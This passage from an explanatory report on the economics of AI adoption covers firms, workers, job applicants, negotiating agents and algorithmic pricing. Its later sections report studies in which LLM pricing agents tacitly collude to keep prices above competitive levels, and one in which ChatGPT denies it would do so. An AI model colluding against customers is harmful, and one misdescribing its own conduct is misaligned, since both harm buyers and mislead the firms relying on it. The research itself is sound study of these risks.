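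The experiment shows more about firms that already use AI than about firms that might start. Baumann and colleagues found no significant effect on whether a firm planned to invest in AI, and about three-quarters of the uninformed firms already planned to. Nearly all the response to domestic news came from firms already using AI. Firms without AI barely changed their forecasts of what domestic rivals would do, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react if the news convinced them. The European and Italian results are also easier to reconcile, because neither team detected an effect on whether firms will use AI or invest in it, but the European team also measured how much they would spend.

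Published accounts of the European experiment disagree about how badly firms misjudged their rivals' AI adoption. In the introduction to their paper, Baumann and colleagues report that firms guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 points too low for Germany, France and Italy. In their non-technical summary, they give an average gap of more than 20 points but don't define it. This may be the average size of the errors, with high and low guesses not cancelling out. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, use the same survey and report a gap of about 18 points for domestic competitors. They also report that around 80% of firms guessed too low, so the 18 might be the average error of those firms alone. The 14-point figure is the safest to quote because it is close to the difference between the average guess of 16% and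 the average true rate of about 28%.

Even the "true" rates are estimates from an earlier round of the survey, and some come from very few firms. Finnish construction companies with 50 or more employees were told that 75% of their peers had invested in AI, a figure based on eight responses.

### From plans to behaviour

Firms in Italy and the rest of the euro area reported only what they intended to do. Someone who has just heard that competitors are ahead may give a higher figure to avoid seeming behind, and even a sincere plan can fail for lack of money or staff. Cullen and colleagues doubt that their respondents were trying to please, since that should have raised the answers for AI as well as for robots. The registration of the Italian study, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, includes a plan to ask some of the firms a year later whether they had adopted AI.

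Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed firms in a large German survey for a year. In June 2024, following his preregistered plan, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), he told one group about studies that had found substantial productivity gains from generative AI and told another group how many firms in their industry used AI. Managers came away with a higher opinion of AI's potential to raise productivity. When the respondent had a lot of influence over the firm's decisions, that change of opinion made the firm more likely to have adopted AI a year later.

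This is the best evidence so far that such news changes what firms do as well as what they plan. But firms later adopted AI because they had come to think it was more productive, and either kind of news could have led them to think so. The evidence therefore doesn't show that rivals' adoption alone was enough to make firms adopt AI.

The news about competitors did have direct effects. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many others in their industry used it, while firms without AI became more optimistic about their business. The price cuts, which benefited customers, look like a response to competition, perhaps because firms that thought they had a cost advantage learned that their rivals had it too.

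None of the three experiments measured deference, meaning how much authority firms gave to AI. The European survey's June 2025 question about investment gave examples of AI that included data analysis, customer service tools and process automation. If Alder heard that Birch was spending more and bought a program to sort incoming claims, it would count as responding to its rival even if it kept all its adjusters. Pressure to spend on AI may later become pressure to drop human review, but showing that would require separate evidence.

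### Fear of falling behind, or learning that it works

A manager who learns that rivals use AI might adopt it for two reasons. She may fear losing customers to them, which is competitive pressure, or she may conclude that AI must be useful because firms like hers are paying for it. She might buy it for the second reason even if her firm had no competitors, much as a dentist might buy a new drill after hearing that dentists in a distant city like theirs.

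How to interpret the experiments depends on whether firms are learning from their rivals or are afraid of falling behind them. If they are learning, better information helps them invest where it pays, and they need no outside help. If they are afraid, they may all spend money without gaining on one another. The European response at least counts against the simplest form of the layoff trap, in which a firm's best rate of automation is the same whatever its rivals do. It fits strategic complementarity better, but learning could produce the same response without strategic pressure.

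Baumann and colleagues used market concentration, the extent to which a few large firms dominate sales, to examine whether firms respond to rivals out of fear or because they learn from them. A monopolist could learn from firms elsewhere but would have no rivals to fear, so fear should matter less as concentration rises. The response to domestic rivals was 0.80 in the less concentrated half of their sample and 0.42 in the more concentrated half, which seems to support the fear explanation.

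The table shows where those numbers come from. The surprise is the true domestic rate minus the firm's guess, in points. The last row is roughly the second row divided by the first.

| | Less concentrated | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in expected investment by domestic rivals, per point of surprise | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Rise in the firm's own planned rate, per point of surprise | 0.14 | 0.14 |
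| Estimated response to domestic rivals | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The same surprise changed firms' own plans by almost exactly the same amount in less and more concentrated markets. The estimated response is larger in less concentrated markets only because the estimate divides the change in plans by the change in expectations about rivals, and firms there revised those expectations less. This estimate is unreliable when the news has hardly moved beliefs. By a common rule of thumb, the statistic that measures this should be at least 10, and in the less concentrated half it was 2.6. Baumann and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

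For robots in Italy, by contrast, Cullen and colleagues estimated a larger response in more concentrated markets (0.73) than in less concentrated ones (0.57), and larger responses among firms with high profit margins. Firms with small market shares also responded more, as expected if fear drives adoption. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that competition is unlikely to be the only motive, since firms in concentrated markets responded too.

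Better data on concentration might not answer the question, because concentration is a poor measure of rivalry. Alder and Birch are the only two firms in their market, yet they compete fiercely on price. A town with fifty restaurants may have only two that lose customers to each other. The number of firms in a market can also affect learning, since a manager with many peers has more examples to learn from.

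The result for foreign rivals is a little more informative. News about similar firms in Germany, France and Italy changed managers' forecasts but had no detectable effect on their spending. If managers only wanted to know whether AI works, this news should have affected their spending too. We would expect this pattern if they mainly feared losing customers to firms nearby. But they may also think that a tool's success in German, under German rules, is weak evidence that it would work for them.

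Menkhoff's German firms without AI became more hopeful about their business when they heard how many competitors had it. This is some evidence for learning, because managers who were mainly afraid should have become gloomier. A sensible reading of all three experiments is that fear and learning both play a part and that nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. A cleaner test would give firms news about companies that use the same technology in the same language but can't take their customers, such as funeral directors in another region.

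### Whether the investment pays

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of firms reported that AI had some effect on their earnings, about the same share as the year before, although many more large organisations were expanding their use of AI agents. The figure measures what respondents believe and doesn't show how large the effects are, but a boom in profits from AI would probably have raised it.

AI can save firms money without raising their profits, because competing firms may pass the savings on to customers, as Alder and Birch did. A survey of profits can't distinguish this outcome from one in which the software is useless.

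Gains that competition has passed on to customers should show up in productivity, but the European evidence for such gains is thin. Ferrando and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in average productivity between euro area firms that used AI and firms that didn't, though users in information technology and research did report higher productivity more often. The measure is rough because it relies on firms' own reports of changes in turnover and employment. Most users also made limited use of AI, as about 70% of firms reported some use but only 7% called it significant. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found almost the same share of users, so Europe's adoption rate doesn't seem unusual.

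Ferrando and colleagues also found little sign that AI users expected to charge less. Firms with significant use expected their selling prices to rise by about 0.85 points more than non-users did, perhaps because they were improving their products or recovering what they spent on AI. These results are compatible with the price cuts in Germany, since Menkhoff measured how firms reacted to news about competitors, whereas Ferrando and colleagues compared users with non-users.

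Some gains may take time. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers with Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that AI lowered productivity at first. Factories that adopted it had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Over a longer period, early adopters that got through this initial dip grew faster on average, but a manager deciding whether to follow her rivals can't know in advance that her firm will get through it. Young firms did better than old ones. These results are preliminary and come from factories before ChatGPT, so they may not apply to an office that buys a chatbot subscription.

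Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step in producing software, and people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Users may also have no more time to try the additional programs, so developers partly compete for the same downloads.

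A software company that judged its rivals by how much code they wrote would therefore greatly overestimate the threat. Their releases would be a better measure, and the number of customers they gained would be better still.

### Real losses and expected ones

The informed and uninformed firms in the European experiment faced the same kinds of competitors and had lost the same amount of business to them, yet they planned to spend different amounts on AI. So beliefs about rivals drive at least part of the spending, and a firm that underestimates its rivals may feel little pressure even while it is losing customers.

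Most firms in the Italian and European experiments guessed too low about their rivals' use of AI, which suggests that firms have felt less pressure because they didn't know how many rivals used it. But the guesses may have been less wrong than they seem. The European figure counted every firm that had ever invested in AI, and the Italian one included firms that only planned to adopt AI or robots by the end of 2024. Only 9% of the firms in the European experiment described their own use of AI as significant. A manager who guessed 16% because she was thinking of serious users hadn't underestimated her rivals, and hearing a figure of 28% might have alarmed her more than the facts justified.

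Baumann and colleagues suggest that governments could cheaply speed up the spread of AI by telling firms how many of their peers have invested. This would help firms that are missing out on a useful tool, but the proposal deserves some caution. The number of investors doesn't show whether they gained anything, and they may have bought AI because they were worried about each other. A campaign that also reported what investors had gained, including those that gained nothing, would help managers decide better.

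Acting on an expected loss can still be reasonable. If early adopters do grow faster after a difficult start, as McElheran and colleagues found, a firm that waits until its customers leave may be several years behind. Firms' responses to an expected loss can also make it real. When the German firms with AI learned how many others had it, they cut their prices, and any competitor without AI had to match them or risk losing customers, whether or not AI had lowered anyone's costs.

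## What pushes workers, job applicants and negotiators to lean on AI?

Individuals, like firms, can feel pushed to use AI because they expect to lose out without it. An insurance adjuster may worry that colleagues with AI will close more claims than she does, and a job applicant may worry that everyone else's cover letter will read better. People often compete for something in fixed supply, such as a promotion, a vacancy or a share of the money in a deal, so one person's gain from AI is more likely to be another's loss.

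### Pressure from managers and from colleagues

Some employers now expect their staff to use AI, and they check whether staff do. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling employees that he expected all of them to use AI. Shopify would ask about AI use in performance reviews, and a team that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. Later that year Meta told its staff that their 2026 reviews would assess what they had achieved with AI. Both are prominent technology companies, so these examples don't show how many workers elsewhere face such demands.

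When an employer sets a target for AI, it is much easier to measure how often workers use it than how much it helps. Suppose Alder tells its adjusters to put at least 80% of their claims through AI and tracks who does. One adjuster decides each claim herself, then opens the software only so that the claim counts toward her target. Another copies whatever figure the software suggests. Both meet the target, but the first has wasted time and the second has stopped judging claims.

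Colleagues can think less of workers who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. The researchers' 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, describes three of them. People expected others to think them lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Participants did rate AI users as lazier and less competent, even compared with employees who had no help. In a hiring task with money at stake, participants who didn't use AI hired AI users less often.

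*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias among 1,026 software engineers who reviewed the same piece of code. Those who believed the code was written with AI rated its author's competence 9% lower on average, and the drop was larger when the author was a woman or an older worker.

These penalties may shrink as AI spreads. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that frequent AI users in the experiments by Reif and colleagues were less likely to see AI users as lazy. When the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI, participants thought AI users were slightly better candidates. Real colleagues know far more about each other than a participant learns from a short description, so the effect in an office could be larger or smaller.

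Workers can avoid the penalty by hiding their AI use, and *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, notes that the prospect of harsh judgement can lead them to do so. Being open about it doesn't necessarily prevent that judgement. In studies of nearly 4,000 people in Britain, described in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people thought less of someone who used AI for a personal message even when that person disclosed it.

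The penalty may therefore do more to discourage workers from admitting that they use AI than from using it. A worker who hides their AI use keeps the extra speed and loses no respect. This may be one reason workers report more AI use than firms do. When workers hide their AI use, a manager who wants to check AI-assisted work more carefully may not know which work to check.

### A penalty for falling below the average

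Hidden use can raise the standard for everyone else, because colleagues see the extra output without knowing how the worker produced it. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models a market in which workers suffer if they produce less than the average. Each worker's payoff is

u = y − χ · max(0, ȳ − y),

where y is her output, ȳ is the average output and χ is the penalty for each unit she falls short. The penalty could be a lower wage, a poor ranking or a greater risk of losing her job.

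Her output is y = k · G(a). Here k is her unaided skill, a is the share of her thinking that she hands to AI, and G is a multiplier that rises with a. Relying on AI also has a delayed cost. Her skill in the next period is

(1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx,

which is what remains after some forgetting, plus what she learns from the work she still does herself, plus what she gains from deliberate practice x. At the same time she builds up cognitive debt, Meng's term for AI-assisted work that she couldn't reproduce or check on her own. The debt grows like a loan with interest, because gaps in her understanding make later learning harder. It does no visible harm until the AI fails or she meets a problem it can't handle, and then it cuts her output.

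Meng argues that workers rely on AI more than is good for them as a group, because each worker's use harms others in three ways. It raises the average that others have to match, adds to the risk that many people fail at once when a shared system goes wrong, and leaves fewer people who can catch the system's errors. The worker bears little of this harm herself, so Meng proposes a tax on AI use that covers all three.

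As a simplified example of the penalty's effect, suppose an adjuster closes 20 claims a day without AI and 20 + 10a if she hands a share a of her work to AI. She will be slower later because she misses practice, a loss equivalent to 10a² claims a day. With no penalty, she does best by handing over half, for a payoff of 25 − 2.5 = 22.5. The table shows her payoff with a penalty of one claim for every claim she falls below the average (χ = 1).

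| | Colleagues hand over half | Colleagues hand over everything |
|---|---|---|
| She hands over half | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| She hands over everything | 20 | 20 |

If a worker's colleagues hand half their work to AI, she should too. If they hand over everything, she has to as well, even though all of them would prefer to return to half. This is strategic complementarity rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so something other than the penalty for holding back has to start the heavy reliance, such as an employer's usage target.

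Meng describes this arms race but leaves it out when solving the model. When all workers are alike, nobody falls below the average, so Meng calculates their AI use as if the penalty were zero. But a penalty can change behavior even if nobody incurs it, as the right-hand column of the table shows. In Meng's solution, workers use too much AI only because of the shared risk and the loss of people who can catch errors, yet the arms race still adds to the proposed tax.

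Meng offers simulations but no data, so support for the assumptions has to come from other research. Two experiments that Meng cites support the idea that AI helps with familiar tasks and can do harm elsewhere. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals with a language model finished writing tasks 37% faster and produced better work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that Boston Consulting Group staff who used AI did worse than others on problems beyond the AI's abilities. Both experiments measured performance on set tasks, so they don't show whether skill declines over the years or whether cognitive debt compounds. Meng also doesn't estimate the penalty for falling below the average.

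In many jobs, the most skilled workers probably don't gain the most from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, reports that 5,172 customer support agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average after receiving an AI assistant that suggested replies. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

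This helps weaker performers, who would otherwise be penalized for falling below the average. It also changes one of Meng's predictions. Meng expects skilled workers to use AI most, lose the most practice and eventually fall behind people who started out less able. If weaker workers gain more from AI, they have more reason to rely on it, and Meng accepts that their skills would then decline faster. A new support agent might reach a decent standard in weeks and then stay there, but nobody can tell from a study of output alone how well she would do without the assistant.

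### When every applicant writes a good letter

Job applicants often use AI because they assume that other applicants do. Suppose five equally good people apply for a job. The employer gives each cover letter a score of 4 and picks one applicant at random, with chances proportional to the scores, so each has a 4/20, or 20%, chance. If one applicant uses AI to raise her score to 6, her chance rises to 6/22, about 27%, and everyone else's falls to 4/22, about 18%.

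Once all five use AI, every letter is better, but each applicant's chance is 6/30, which is 20% again. An applicant who went back to writing her own letter would have a chance of only 4/28, about 14%. This contest over relative standing would be fairly harmless if the applicants really were equally good, since AI costs them little.

Now suppose one applicant is much better than the other four and her letter shows it, scoring 8 while theirs score 3 each. Her chance is 8/20, or 40%, and theirs is 15% each. If AI brings every letter up to 8, all five have a 20% chance, and the employer is half as likely to hire the best applicant.

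Economists call an application letter that a programmer writes herself a signal. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action that takes effort can reveal a person's ability if able people find it easier. A programmer who understands a job can quickly explain how she would do it, while one who doesn't would need much longer to write something as convincing. When AI can write a convincing letter for either of them in seconds, employers can no longer use the letter to tell them apart.

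*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this loss on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a written proposal and a price. The paper examines about 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. It uses a language model to score how closely each proposal responds to the job description, and compares proposals from before and after ChatGPT's release.

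Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job (roughly the typical difference between proposals) improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, a large amount when bids run from $30 to $250. Workers who put more effort into their proposals wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to finish the job successfully. After ChatGPT's release, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

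The average job also attracted more applications, rising from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and each application was less than half as likely to succeed. This gives workers another reason to use AI, because someone who needs a certain number of jobs now has to apply for about twice as many. Part of the increase may have other causes, since Galdin and Silbert compare two periods and can't see who used outside tools such as ChatGPT.

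Employers still filled nearly as many of their jobs. The lowest bidder won only 16% of the jobs they awarded, down from 24%, so employers didn't generally ignore the proposals and take the cheapest offer. The drop doesn't show that they cared less about price, because there were twice as many bidders. Employers could also look at a worker's ratings and past jobs, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that such visible facts account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Newcomers, who sent a fifth of all applications in the later period, have no ratings or past jobs to show. An employer could ask for a live interview or a paid trial instead, but that is easier to justify for a permanent post than for a $100 job.

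Galdin and Silbert simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but with employers unable to learn anything from workers' proposals. Employers hired workers in the most able fifth 19% less often and workers in the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% because workers had to compete more on price, which was harder for able workers because they tended to have higher costs. Employers were slightly better off, as lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

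These results come from a simulation that assumes proposals become completely useless and nothing else changes, so the real losses could be smaller. If AI also helps weaker programmers do the job, as it helped the weaker support agents, an employer loses less by hiring one of them. Proposals were also an imperfect guide before ChatGPT. Their correlation with estimated ability was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match, so some good programmers must have written poor proposals. A programmer who writes excellent code but awkward English may now be considered for jobs that she would have missed before.

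### Bargaining through unequal agents

When two people bargain through AI agents, the one with the better agent may get a larger share of the money. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested this with agents that haggled over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and they could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

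The baseline was a negotiation in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, acted for both sides. The average sale price fell by 7% to 14% when the seller used one of three weaker models instead, and rose by 1% to 2% when the buyer did. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, since the product costs the seller the same whatever it sells for. But these figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect house sales.

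Some weak agents also made plain mistakes. The worst buyer's agent went over its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Others told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Agents with larger budgets generally bargained less hard, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. Newer models may no longer have many of these faults, but the best models could still outperform the cheapest.

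Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found such a gap with newer models and people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded in four markets without asking for approval. In two of the markets, each agent was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees later exchanged the goods from one of the other markets, where every agent ran on Opus.

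An agent running on Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than one running on the weaker model, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was only $12, so these differences are sizeable. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference, which suggests that people with the weaker model couldn't easily make up for it with better instructions.

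People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they had done worse, and rated their deals no less fair than other people did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Weaker agents could therefore cost people money for years without prompting them to upgrade. Companies that sell stronger agents have a reason to point out the difference. Anthropic is one of them, and its volunteers were its own staff, so a test by outsiders with ordinary shoppers would be more convincing.

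If everyone upgraded, the gains in price would cancel out, and the better agents would be worth their cost only if they also found deals that people would otherwise miss. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked for gains from such deals by giving all the players in a bargaining game access to the same model. The 243 participants played in groups of three and traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so a swap could leave both sides better off.

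Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser suggested moves, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't change it. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

When the researchers asked which kind of help they would want in future, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and the rest wanted none. But groups earned most with the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Groups with the delegate did about 8 percentage points better, compared with 3 points for the coach and 1 for the adviser. Even the 8-point difference could be luck, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10).

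One explanation is that players weakened good suggestions. They changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 31% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. However, each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond, so players had little time to consider its advice. The researchers also point out that cautious, even swaps can build trust between people who will deal with each other again, but the game didn't reward building trust.

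The delegates didn't appear to enrich their users at other players' expense. In the games with a delegate, players who made all their own offers earned slightly more than players who used it, though they may have been better at bargaining. Since everyone had the same model, the experiment can't show what would happen if one player had a much stronger agent than the others. It does show that many people want to keep the final say, which may slow the spread of delegation even where delegating would earn them more.

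Many negotiations were unequal before AI. When Alder offers $3,200 for a ceiling that cost $4,000 to repair, it can draw on lawyers, adjusters and thousands of past cases, while the homeowner has only a policy he has never read. A lawyer might charge him more than the $800 in dispute, so without AI he would probably get no advice. Even a mediocre chatbot could help him find the clause that covers burst pipes and draft an appeal. If Alder has been offering less to people who seldom argue, that tactic would stop working once AI made it easy for them to argue.

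The chatbot might also misread the policy and persuade him to turn down a fair offer. If appeals multiply as job applications have, Alder may give each one less attention or buy a stronger agent to answer them.

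## What happens to prices when rivals let software set them?

Many companies have let software set prices for years, though they would hesitate to let it settle a claim. Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson studied more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon and found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Such software saves staff time and can cut prices within minutes when demand falls. It may also lead to tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so.

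### How software learns not to undercut

Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, cover 40,000 homes between them. They split the customers equally when they charge the same premium. If one charges less, it takes 1,000 customers from the other for each dollar of difference in the monthly premium. At the start of every month, each insurer's software sets a margin over cost of either $25 or $30. The table gives monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with Alder's first.

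| | Birch charges $30 | Birch charges $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder charges $30 | 600, 600 | 450, 625 |
| Alder charges $25 | 625, 450 | 500, 500 |

In any single month the insurers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more with the $25 margin whatever the other does. Customers benefit, since together they pay $200,000 less when both insurers choose that lower margin. But the insurers compete again every month, and software that records past prices can learn what tends to happen after a price cut.

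1. Alder's software starts by choosing at random. It keeps a score for each price in each situation, where a situation is the pair of prices that the two insurers charged last month.
2. After a month in which both charged $30, it tries $25. Birch stays at $30, and Alder earns 625 instead of 600.
3. Birch's software has already found that $30 earns only 450 against a cheaper rival, so next month it charges $25 too. Both insurers earn 500.
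4. Both programs have also tried going back to $30 after a month of low prices, and it scored well whenever they happened to do it together. They return to $30.
5. The score for a cut includes the profits of the months after it, so it falls below the score for staying at $30. As the software experiments less, it stops cutting.

The price cut earned Alder an extra $25,000, then cost it $100,000 a month later. If the software discounts next month's dollar to 95 cents, the cut produces a net loss of 0.95 × $100,000 − $25,000 = $70,000.

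Computer scientists call this method Q-learning. After each period, the program replaces the score Q of the price it has just charged with

(1 − α)Q + α(π + δV).

Here π is the profit it earned, V is the best score available in the situation that follows, δ is the weight on the future (0.95 above), and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. A rival's retaliation affects the score only through V, which is lower after a price cut because the next month is less profitable.

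When Alder and Birch dropped human review, both ended up poorer and their customers got cheaper premiums. Here their software has settled on high prices, so both insurers earn 600 instead of 500, and their customers pay the whole difference. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma might welcome a rule that stopped them all, but firms that profit from high prices set by software have a strong reason to oppose one.

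Experiments can test whether two programs would really settle on $30. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs choose among 15 prices in a simulated market and ran each version 1,000 times. In their main example, two programs earned profits 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, pairs of sellers often colluded tacitly, but groups of three rarely did and larger groups almost never did, although some later experiments found more collusion among three or four. Software may therefore matter most in markets with a few sellers, where people would struggle to coordinate.

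To check whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price and watched the other. The other cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to the old price within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price first ended up worse off more than 95% of the time. When the programs had no record of past prices, or gave no weight to future profits, they charged close to the competitive price. So they were able to find that price, and they settled on a higher one only when retaliation was possible.

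### Slow learners and the case against alarm

At a middling setting, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is roughly eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its old level.

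*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) argues that this kind of learning usually fails to meet the conditions for a cartel risk in practice. It finds that Q-learning reaches collusive prices too slowly to matter for the firm's objective, and objects that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm. A manager at Alder would probably not let software charge random premiums for a year in the hope that Birch had bought the same product and would leave it running. These objections seem strong enough to rule out simple Q-learning as a major cause of high prices in ordinary shops, but they apply less to software that is already competent when a firm buys it.

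### Language models as price setters

A large language model can set prices in a market without first being trained there. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested how such models behave when they compete.

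Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices over 300 periods. In each period, each agent received its own cost, both agents' prices and its own sales from the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92.

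The pricing agents received one of two sets of instructions, which differed by a few lines. The first ended by repeating that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first set produced clearly higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. Prices with the second set averaged about 1.69. When asked, agents with the first set also said that lower prices sell more, so they already had that information.

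Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with one of the warnings and let it set the price again. The agent then charged about 0.04 more on average. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. This is good evidence that fear of a price war, or at least text expressing it, keeps the agents' prices up. But the effect of a single note is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between competitive and monopoly prices.

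The problem persists in at least one newer model. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved differently when Garra (2026) reran the experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level. A firm's choice of model and a sentence or two in its instructions may therefore determine whether its customers pay competitive prices. The firm may not know what effect these choices have. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

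A firm's gains also depend on how its instructions compare with its rival's. When one agent had the first version and the other had the second, both earned more than they would have under competition, but the more aggressive agent charged less and earned more than its rival. If managers noticed this, they might all switch to more aggressive instructions, which would bring prices down. But this only compares two rivals in the same market, so it doesn't prove that a firm already sharing near-monopoly profits would gain by switching.

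Similar results appear when firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), GPT-4 agents chose both output and investment. In nine runs with two firms, average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive benchmark. In three runs with five firms of different sizes, they ranged from 12% to 32% above it. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than it would have under competition and made more than twice the profit. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

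GPT-4 behaved competitively against a program that always made the most profitable reply to the previous period's output. When Deshpande and Jacobson had such programs run the two largest of the five firms, which had 60% of the market, the price fell almost to the competitive level. They conclude that the high prices came from coordination, since GPT-4 could find the competitive output when it could not coordinate with its opponent. That is plausible, but a more direct test would be to force one agent to raise its output, as Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, and see whether the others retaliate.

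Profits can also stay high because no firm's software tries anything new. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper in *Strategy Science*, models firms that let AI agents choose their whole business model from a huge catalogue. An agent sees results only for the options it chooses. Over time it learns to predict those results nearly perfectly, and it stops experimenting. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. For example, Alder's agent might wrongly predict that a cheap policy covering only fire and flood would lose money, so it would never sell one and never discover the mistake.

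Managers in the model could add a new idea to the catalogue and restart the learning, but they sensibly choose not to when profits are already good. Customers then miss out on products that might have suited them, even without collusion. The model covers business strategy rather than prices and isn't based on data. It shows that profits can stay high in such a market, but not that they usually will.

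### Higher prices from faster software

Software can raise prices even if it learns nothing and never retaliates. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2021), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay explained how this can happen when one firm is able to change its prices more often than another.

Suppose Alder and Birch can now choose any margin. If they set prices at the same time, each charges a margin of $20 and earns $400,000 a month, because neither can earn more by changing its price alone. Now suppose Birch sets its premium once a month, while Alder's software checks that premium every hour and sets Alder's own to whatever is most profitable in response. In this market, Alder's most profitable margin is always halfway between $20 and Birch's margin.

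Birch can now raise its margin to $30, knowing that Alder will go up to $25. Birch keeps 15,000 customers and earns $450,000. Alder has 25,000 customers and earns $625,000. Both earn more than before, and their customers pay $275,000 a month more. Without the fast software, Birch wouldn't have risked this, because if Alder had stayed at $20, Birch would have kept only 10,000 customers and earned $300,000.

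Birch is under no competitive pressure to match the speed of Alder's software, even though Alder gains more from the arrangement than Birch does. If Birch caught up, both would go back to a margin of $20, and Birch would lose $50,000 a month.

Brown and MacKay found the expected pattern in the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some retailers changed their prices every hour and others only once a day or once a week, and the slower ones charged more for the same products. They estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by about 5% compared with a market where all five set prices at the same time. The example above exaggerates the effect because it assumes that no customer gives up insurance.

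### What German petrol stations add

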